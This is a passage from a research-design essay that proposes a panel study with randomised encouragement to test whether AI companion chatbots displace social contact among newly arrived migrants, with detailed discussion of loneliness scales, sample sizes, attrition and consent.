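The full UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 questions, such as how often people feel that they lack companionship. Daniel Russell, the psychologist who developed its current version, reported alphas of .89 to .94 and a correlation of .73 between scores a year apart. A common three-question version asks about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated, and had an alpha of .72 when researchers introduced it. (HomeNet's three questions did worse.)

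The De Jong Gierveld scale, from the Netherlands, has 11 questions and usually an alpha between .80 and .90. A six-question version has an alpha of just over .70. The scale separates emotional loneliness, the lack of a close bond, from social loneliness, the lack of a wider circle. This distinction is useful because an AI companion might relieve one and not the other. Leila might feel less empty after chatting with an AI every night but still feel that she has too few people to rely on.

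Single questions are short and easy to translate, but their reliability is hard to establish. Zhang and colleagues' well-being score includes one such item, "I feel lonely". The whole score had an alpha of .88 in the first survey, but that doesn't measure the reliability of the loneliness item alone.

Measuring change is harder than measuring a level, because the error in both surveys affects the difference between them. If a scale is equally reliable and equally variable in both surveys,

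reliability of change = (reliability − correlation between surveys) / (1 − correlation between surveys)

Russell's figures imply a correlation of about .81 (.73 / .90) between people's true loneliness at two points a year apart. The table applies that figure to each scale, with .50 as a guess for a single question.

| Scale | Assumed reliability | Reliability of change over a year |
|---|---|---|
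| UCLA, 20 questions | .90 | .63 |
| De Jong Gierveld, 11 questions | .85 | .52 |
| De Jong Gierveld, 6 questions | .73 | .34 |
| UCLA, 3 questions | .72 | .33 |
| Single question | .50 | .16 |

With a single question, only about a sixth of the differences in how much people's loneliness seems to change would be real. That share should be higher for newcomers if their loneliness changes more than other people's. Random error matters less when comparing the averages of two randomised groups, but a trial using the single question would still need about 1.8 times as many people as one using the 20-question scale (.90 / .50).

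The 11-question De Jong Gierveld scale is probably the best choice for the main surveys. A single question such as *How lonely do you feel right now?* suits experience sampling, because errors partly cancel out over many answers. Whichever measure they use, researchers should ask some participants how they understood the questions, because a question about companionship is ambiguous for someone who thinks her chatbot provides it. A question about having people to rely on is clearer.

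### Do the questions mean the same in every language?

Measurement invariance means that people with the same true loneliness give the same answers on average, whatever their language or group. For one question, the usual model is

answer = intercept + loading × true loneliness + error

A question's loading is how strongly answers to it vary with loneliness, and its intercept is the expected answer when the loneliness factor is zero. Researchers test invariance in stages, forcing more of these values to be equal across languages each time and checking whether the model still fits.

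| What is equal across languages | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|
| Only which questions belong together | Neither averages nor the size of effects |
| Also the loadings | Sizes of effects and associations, but not average loneliness |
| Also the intercepts | Average loneliness |

Suppose Arabic and Ukrainian speakers are equally lonely, but the Arabic version of a question about missing other people makes respondents think of relatives abroad and raises their answers by 0.6 points. Arabic speakers will then score 0.1 points higher on a six-question average. If the standard deviation is 0.8, that is a false gap of 0.125 standard deviations, slightly more than the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI.

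A failed test of intercepts therefore rules out a simple comparison of the two groups' averages, but other comparisons can still be valid. In a trial that randomises people within each language group, the extra 0.6 points affect both arms equally and cancel out. They also cancel out when researchers measure change over time, provided the question keeps the same meaning. Its meaning could shift if a newcomer answers the first survey in Arabic and the second in German, so participants should keep to one language.

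Unequal loadings are more serious. If a companion lowers true loneliness by 0.4 points in both groups, scores on a question will fall by 0.4 in the group where its loading is 1 and by 0.2 in the group where its loading is 0.5. Researchers might conclude that companions help one group twice as much.

If only one or two questions cause the failure, researchers can let those differ between languages in the model and rely on the others. If most questions do, it is safer to analyse each language separately. Even a successful test may miss a real difference in how the questions work if the groups are small. And if shame leads one group to understate its loneliness equally on every question, the result will look like a true difference in loneliness.

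### What else changed in people's lives?

Researchers also need to measure the events that could affect both companion use and contact with others. A calendar is better than a general question about the past year because it shows what happened first:

- *Since the last survey, did any of these happen, and in which month: starting or losing a job, moving home, a partner or relative arriving or leaving, a decision about your right to stay, starting or finishing a language course, a serious illness?*
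- *How easily can you chat with a neighbour in the local language, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very easily)?*
- *How many hours did you work or study last week?*

The first survey should also ask for the date of arrival, the reason for moving and the number of relatives already in the city. If a migrant moved out of a hostel in May and started using an AI companion in July, her loss of contact with hostel neighbours in June can't be an effect of the companion. A yearly question about moving would not show this order of events.

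### Can people say what they would have done instead?

The most direct question about displacement asks participants to imagine the alternative:

- *Think of the last time you chatted with an AI for company. If it had not been available, what would you most likely have done: met someone, called or messaged someone, spent time with the people you live with, watched or read something, worked, slept, or something else?*

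The answers could show which activities are worth measuring. If nearly everyone says they would otherwise have watched television or slept, a large immediate loss of time with people is less likely. If many say they would have called relatives, researchers should look closely at ties abroad.

The answers should not be used as an estimate of the effect, because people may not know what they would have done. In Hall and colleagues' experiment, many people who gave up social media said they had more contact with others, but the diaries did not show an increase. They were recalling something that had happened, which should be easier than imagining something that didn't. Chatbot users might also choose the answer that makes their use look harmless.

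The question also covers only one evening at a time. Leila may truthfully say that she would have watched television on each night she spent with an AI companion, because nobody had invited her out. But if people had stopped inviting her after she turned them down in the spring, the companion could still have displaced time with them on those evenings.

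## What study could detect displacement among migrants?

To detect displacement among migrants, researchers would need to enrol several thousand people before they moved, survey them every few months, and then encourage some of them, chosen at random, to either increase or reduce their use of companion AI. Nobody has run such a study. Several numbers in the protocol proposed below are guesses that a pilot would have to check.

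*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) repeats the old advice that anyone planning an observational study should first ask how they would run it as an experiment. The ideal experiment here would make half of a large group of newcomers use an AI companion for two years and keep the other half from using one. Researchers couldn't enforce that, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't allow it. The proposed study would instead observe people's own choices for a year and then randomise who receives an encouragement.

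### Whom to recruit

One health study recruited Filipino emigrants before they left. Filipinos with permission to settle abroad must first attend a government seminar, and airport officials turn back anyone whose passport lacks the seminar's stamp. *Health of Philippine Emigrants Study (HoPES)* (Gee, de Castro and colleagues, 2018) describes enrolling 832 people bound for the United States at these seminars in 2017. About 90% of attendees leave within two months.

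The proposed panel would recruit at the same seminars, enrolling adults who are moving to the United States or Canada. Filipino emigrants tend to speak English well, so language learning is less likely to distort the results than among Syrians in Germany. Recruitment would take at least two years, which would helpfully stagger their arrival dates.

These emigrants would not represent all migrants. Many of them move to join relatives or take up a job, so they have some ties when they arrive. Refugees usually leave without attending a seminar, so a parallel study would have to enrol them in their first weeks after arrival and would lack a baseline from before the move.

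That baseline is limited because a woman's contacts in Cebu are a poor guide to how many people she would see in Chicago without a chatbot. The first survey is mainly useful for recording what life in Chicago can't have caused, such as her earlier loneliness, her past chatbot use and the number of relatives she has in Chicago. A survey a month after she arrives would provide the baseline for local contact.

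### Why include people who stay?

HoPES also followed 805 people who planned to stay in the Philippines. *Health selection on self-rated health and the healthy migrant effect* (Bacong, Hing and colleagues, 2022) reports the share of each group who often or always felt isolated. Among emigrants, the share rose by 5.6 percentage points, from 9.2% before the move to 14.8% a year later. Among non-migrants, it fell from 20.7% to 16.9%. Relative to non-migrants, the share of emigrants who felt isolated therefore rose by 9.4 points.

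Non-migrants are more useful for comparing changes than levels. They were more than twice as likely as migrants to feel isolated at the start, even though HoPES had matched the groups on age, sex, education and whether they lived in a city. The comparison is also limited because the later figures leave out people who had dropped out.

The proposed study would follow 1,500 matched non-migrants, whose answers would show whether a new chatbot had made everyone chat more. They would be less useful for testing whether companions displace more contact among migrants than among other people. With about 1,400 non-migrants and 4,900 migrants completing the study, researchers could reliably detect a difference between the two groups' standardised effects only if it were about .08 or larger.

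### When to ask

| When | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar, shortly before departure | All migrants | Loneliness, personality, past chatbot use, relatives at the destination |
| Months 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 after arrival | All migrants | Companion use by purpose, named contacts, loneliness, dated life events |
| One week in each of months 1, 6, 12 and 14 | 600 migrants chosen at random | Short questionnaires several times a day, with phone records of app use |
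| Months 12 to 14 | All eligible migrants | Randomised encouragement |
| Months 14 and 18 | All migrants | The same survey as in months 1 to 12 |

Non-migrants would answer the same surveys, counted from the date they joined, but would not take part in the daily questionnaires or the encouragement.

No single interval between surveys suits every kind of displacement. *Effect Size Guidelines for Cross-Lagged Effects* (Orth, Meier and colleagues, 2022) explains that a lagged effect should grow as the interval lengthens, peak and then shrink, and that the peak could come after minutes or years. A skipped dinner would show up in the daily questionnaires, and a friendship that fades over six months in the surveys.

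The daily questionnaires are the most tiring part, so only some participants would get them. *BioClock*, a trial protocol for treating depression with bright light, similarly limits repeated phone questionnaires to 120 people. Its simulations showed more than 90% power to detect effects of .3, but an evening's chatting probably has a much smaller effect. Sending 600 people a questionnaire every day for four weeks would produce 16,800 questionnaires. If participants completed two-thirds of them, the smallest within-person association researchers could detect would be about .03, and larger in practice because one person's days resemble each other.

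Participants should install any recording software after they arrive. In their pilot, Gee and colleagues gave people activity monitors, but some forgot to use them while travelling and others lost them.

### Encouraging people to chat more or less

After a year, researchers would divide the migrants into those who already used a companion at least weekly and those who didn't, and randomise within each group:

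- **Non-users:** Half would get an invitation to chat with a companion app about their day for ten minutes daily over eight weeks. The other half would get an invitation to write about their day in a private diary.
- **Users:** Half would get an offer of payment to stop using AI for company for eight weeks. The other half would carry on as usual.

Eight weeks should be long enough for people to form a relationship with a chatbot, since Guingrich and Graziano cite research suggesting that this takes about a week of regular use. The diary gives non-users in both halves a similar amount of time alone with their thoughts, which the French trial didn't do.

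The pause would cover only companionship. If people also had to give up translation, they might talk less to their neighbours, and researchers would wrongly attribute the change to losing the companion. Researchers should pay people after the final survey, so that nobody spends the money on evenings out during the study.

Researchers could then compare everyone steered towards more use with everyone steered towards less. Suppose 50% of invited non-users chat regularly, compared with 10% of those given a diary. Suppose also that 50% of users offered payment keep chatting, compared with 90% of the rest. The difference in use would then be 40 percentage points among both non-users and users.

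Paying everyone to avoid companions would be simpler but could not produce such a large difference. No more than 30% of the people in Folk and Dunn's survey used chatbots socially in any wave, so payment could reduce use by at most about 30 percentage points.

Combining the groups assumes that starting and stopping have equal and opposite effects. That may be wrong, because someone who has let friendships lapse may not be able to revive them in eight weeks. Researchers should also report the two groups separately, although those estimates would be less precise.

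### How many people?

For the year of observation, the rough number of people needed to detect a standardised association *r* is

*n* = (2.8 / *r*)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the association. Orth and colleagues collected published lagged effects from several fields of psychology and found a median of .05 for random-intercept models and .07 for ordinary cross-lagged models. Detecting an effect of .05 requires about 3,140 people to complete the study. With 169 participants, HomeNet could reliably detect only effects of about .22 or larger.

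For the encouragement, the total needed in two equal groups is

*n* = 4 × (2.8 / (effect of use × difference in uptake))²

The table assumes that companion use changes contact by 0.2 standard deviations among people who change their use because of the encouragement. If the standard deviation is four people seen per week, that is a change of 0.8 people per week. The last two columns show how many migrants researchers would have to recruit if they kept 66% of them, as HomeNet did, or 53%, as HoPES did with emigrants after one year.

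| Aim | People who must complete | Recruits if 66% stay | Recruits if 53% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an association of .05 | 3,140 | 4,750 | 5,900 |
| Encouragement with a 40-point difference in uptake | 4,900 | 7,400 | 9,300 |
| Encouragement with a 10-point difference in uptake | 78,000 | 118,000 | 147,000 |

The last row shows what would have happened if researchers had relied on an encouragement as weak as the free internet offer in HomeNet's second study. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in take-up between the groups. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* gives the example of a programme with 10% take-up, which needs 100 times as many people as one with full take-up. In a less extreme example from *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects* (2016),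 a fall in the share of people following their assignment from 63% to 40% multiplies the required sample by about 2.5.

The rule can be too pessimistic. If the people most affected by a treatment are also the most likely to accept it, the average effect among those who accept is larger, and power falls less than the rule predicts. Perhaps the migrants who would get most absorbed in a companion are the most likely to accept an invitation to try one. But nobody knows this in advance, and J-PAL's *Power calculations* advises planners to err on the side of pessimism about take-up.

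A cautious plan would therefore recruit about 10,000 migrants, to allow for some dropping out during the encouragement. That is 12 times as many emigrants as HoPES enrolled in around nine months with 22 staff in the Philippines. The proposed first survey would be shorter than HoPES's and include no blood samples, but the study would still be expensive.

#### What repeated surveys change

These formulas assume one outcome measurement per person. McKenzie (2012) explains in *Beyond baseline and follow-up* that extra surveys can reduce the number of people needed, because averaging several measurements reduces noise. Contact is a good candidate for repeated measurement, since a person may see nobody one week and eight people the next.

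If contact correlates .50 between any two surveys and the encouragement has the same effect at every follow-up, adjusting for one earlier survey would reduce the 4,900 to about 3,700. Adding a second follow-up would reduce it further, to about 2,450. This reduction would be smaller if the effect had disappeared by month 18, four months after the encouragement ended.

Random-intercept models can need more people than the rough formula suggests, because they use only the variation within each person. In a planning simulation of six surveys of about 500 people, *Political Polarization and Wellbeing* found a 70% chance of detecting an effect of .15. The rough formula gives more than 90%. If that result carried over, detecting an effect of .05 would take about 5,700 people instead of 3,140, and 4,900 people would be enough to detect an effect of about .054.

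Researchers should therefore simulate the design they plan to use. *Power Analysis for the Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model* (2022) describes how to generate thousands of artificial datasets with a known effect, fit the model to each and count how often it detects the effect. That rate depends on the number of surveys, the reliability of the scales, missing answers and how much of the variation is stable over time. The stable share is hard to guess for newcomers, whose lives may change more from month to month than those of people in earlier panels.

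The simulation should also cover selection. *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?* followed 387 Chinese undergraduates over four surveys. In its simulations, the chance of detecting the correlation between students' stable levels of confidence and reliance on AI was only 44.2%, although one of the within-person effects was almost certain to be detected. In a study of companions, the equivalent correlation would show whether people who are usually lonely also usually chat more. A small study could easily miss this correlation and underestimate selection.

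An unreliable loneliness scale can produce false effects as large as the .05 that the panel is meant to find, and a large sample would not remove them. This is the main reason to add a randomised encouragement.

### What each explanation predicts

Before collecting data, the researchers should choose a main outcome and publish what they expect under each explanation. The main outcome could be how many times a participant met named local contacts in person in the past four weeks. Calls home, closeness, lost ties and loneliness would be secondary outcomes.

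| Explanation | Contact before companion use rises | Contact after use rises | People encouraged to use companions more | Daily questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Follows the same trend as for similar non-users | Falls below that trend | Meet people less | People chat first and then see others less than usual |
| Selection | Is already low or falling | Continues on its earlier course | Meet people as often as the other group | Plans fall through or evenings are empty before people chat |
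| Both | Is already low or falling | Falls further than the earlier trend predicts | Meet people less | Both sequences occur |
| Augmentation | Follows the same trend as for similar non-users | Rises above that trend | Meet people more | People chat first and then see others more than usual |
| Replacement of other screen time only | Follows the same trend as for similar non-users | Stays on that trend | Meet people as often, but spend less time on other screens | Chatting replaces television or scrolling |

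"Below that trend" matters because a newcomer's contacts, like Marta's, could rise and still be fewer than they would have been without the app.

The encouragement is the best test of whether companion use affects contact, but it can't show that the effect is exactly zero. With 4,900 people and a 40-point difference in uptake, the margin of error would be about ±0.14 standard deviations, or roughly half a person per week in the example above. A result close to zero would rule out losses much larger than this margin.

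The results in the columns might also conflict. If contact fell after use rose, but the encouragement made no difference to contact, an unmeasured event such as a change of shift at work could explain the fall. Displacement might also take longer than six months, or mostly affect people whose use the encouragement didn't change. The researchers should say in advance that they would call this result unresolved, so that they aren't tempted to pick the column they prefer.

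### Keeping track of people who move

HoPES shows that migrants can be hard to retain in a study. Its pilot kept 96% of 53 people for a year, and the main study allowed for 20% attrition over three years. After one year, the main study had kept 94.3% of non-migrants but only 52.9% of emigrants. The emigrants who dropped out were older and under slightly more financial strain than those who stayed in the study.

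Other mobile groups are also hard to keep in a panel study. GESIS, a German data archive, lists 6,989 respondents for the summer 2019 wave of a panel of Germans who had moved abroad or returned, and 5,794 for the next wave, which began that November.

Dropout could hide displacement if the loneliest people leave the study. This is plausible because *Who stays?* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that lonelier people were more likely to drop out early from a study of older Chinese immigrants in Chicago. Suppose companion AI reduces meetings by two a month for half of its users and has no effect on the other half, so the true average loss is one. If 40% of the affected half and 60% of the unaffected half answer the final survey, the average loss among those who answer is only 0.8.

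Several of HoPES's methods are still worth copying. The team collected contact details for relatives and friends in both countries, checked that people had arrived safely, and posted a payment at three months to confirm their addresses. Researchers should also keep inviting people who miss a survey. In the Chicago study, 675 people missed at least one, but 259 of them later took part again.

People who move to another city or return to the Philippines should remain in the study, because a companion might affect the decision to move. For instance, it might comfort a homesick person enough that he doesn't go home. The surveys should record the date and reason for each move, since a man who moves from Chicago to Toronto will lose most of his weekly meetings whether or not he uses a companion.

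Because the encouragement would start after a year, dropout before then would limit whom the results describe but could not make the two groups differ systematically. Dropout after randomisation could bias the comparison between them, so most of the budget for reminders and home visits should go to months 12 to 18.

### When apps change, and when to stop

During two years of recruitment and 18 months of follow-up, some companion apps will probably close or change substantially. The surveys should therefore count companion use across all apps and record the dates of major updates. An invited participant whose app closed could choose another. The staggered arrival dates would help separate the effect of an update from the effect of longer use.

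They also need rules for ending the encouragement early:

- **For one person:** Staff would end the encouragement if someone reported suicidal thoughts or became much lonelier or more depressed, and would put that person in touch with a human counsellor. The person could still answer surveys.
- **For low uptake:** If the first 1,000 people showed a difference in uptake of less than 20 points, the researchers would stop and redesign the encouragement. At 20 points, the study would need almost 20,000 people to complete it.
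- **For harm:** An independent committee would compare the groups once, halfway through, and stop the trial if one group were clearly worse off. A strict threshold, such as *p* < .001, would make it unlikely that the committee stopped because of chance.

The rule on uptake does not involve looking at anybody's contact or loneliness, so it would not bias the main result.

### Consent, chat logs and lonely participants

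People at a compulsory government seminar may worry that refusing to take part in a study will harm their chances of leaving the country. HoPES staff told them explicitly that refusing would not affect their permission to emigrate. It would be better still to approach people only after they had received their passport stamp, with no officials in the room.

Participants should also be able to agree to some parts of the study and refuse others. Kosyakova, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *International Mobility Panel of Migrants in Germany (IMPa) Cohort 1 Wave 1*, report that 89.4% of respondents agreed to further contact and 92.0% agreed to let researchers link their answers to employment records. The panel asked about each separately, and 2,329 people agreed to further contact but refused the link. A single question might have lost them. When people refused either request, the panel asked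 them once to reconsider. Somebody with a temporary permit could take that as pressure, so the proposed study would not ask again after a refusal.

Chat logs are the most sensitive data. A person might tell a companion about working without a permit, or about a relative who has overstayed a visa. Researchers can promise to keep the messages private, but a court order or a data breach could still expose them. The safest policy is never to hold the messages, and to have software on the participant's phone send only the daily minutes of companion use for each purpose. Researchers would not accept full logs from people with insecure legal status, and would not pay anyone extra for logs, since that would put the most pressure on people who needed money. These rules would leave researchers with less detail about what migrants discuss with companions.

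The French trial found that using a companion made participants lonelier, so encouraging people to start using one is now harder to justify. The proposed study would not invite anyone who scored as severely lonely or depressed, and the consent form would describe the French result. Taking a companion away from an isolated person could also do harm, so people offered the pause could resume chatting at any time.

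Because of these exclusions, the trial would provide little evidence on whether a companion harms or helps very lonely people who have not yet tried one, and they may be the group that matters most. Researchers would still follow them with surveys, but without randomisation.

An ethics committee might allow the pause but not the invitation, in which case all 4,900 people would have to be existing users. If 30% of migrants used companion AI, about 16,300 migrants would have to complete the study, or perhaps half as many with two follow-ups.

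### A cheaper version

Most research teams could not afford this. A much cheaper alternative would be to add a few questions to the German panel that Kosyakova and colleagues describe. Of the 700,000 people invited by post, 41,637 completed the online questionnaire, which was available in 19 languages. The panel oversampled recent arrivals. Participants are re-interviewed every year, even if they leave Germany, and the questionnaire already covers social contacts. The researchers plan to start a new cohort every two years.

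Four questions would take only a minute or two:

- *On how many of the past seven days did you chat with an AI for company or comfort?*
- *In which month and year did you first do this?*
- *How many people living near you did you meet socially in the past seven days?*
- *How often do you feel lonely?*

The panel is probably large enough. In the first cohort, 15,271 respondents had lived in Germany for two years or less. If 89% of a similar group agreed to further contact and half of those kept answering, about 6,800 would remain. The linked employment records show when people started and lost jobs, so researchers could check, without relying on memory, whether somebody had lost a job before turning to a chatbot.

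This version could show how many newcomers use AI companions and whether lonely people are more likely to start. With at least three surveys, it could also show whether people meet fewer others after years in which they chatted with companions more than usual for them. If they clearly met more people after those years, that would be evidence against substantial displacement.

This study could not show that AI companions had caused any loss of contact, because nobody would randomise who used them. Annual surveys would also rarely show whether a migrant's contacts had begun to fall before she started using a companion. The count of contacts would miss turnover, in which new contacts replace lost ones, and the single question about loneliness could easily produce false effects.

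The results would also come from an unusual group of migrants. Only 5.9% of the people invited completed the first questionnaire, and 64% of those who did had a degree, compared with 35% after weighting. The sample comes from employment and benefit records, so it leaves out many students and self-employed people. Weighting can correct for education, but not for differences missing from the records, such as how much time people spend with friends.

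Even so, the answers would help in planning the larger study by showing how many newcomers already use companions and how much their contact varies from year to year. Both figures are among the assumptions in the sample-size calculations above.
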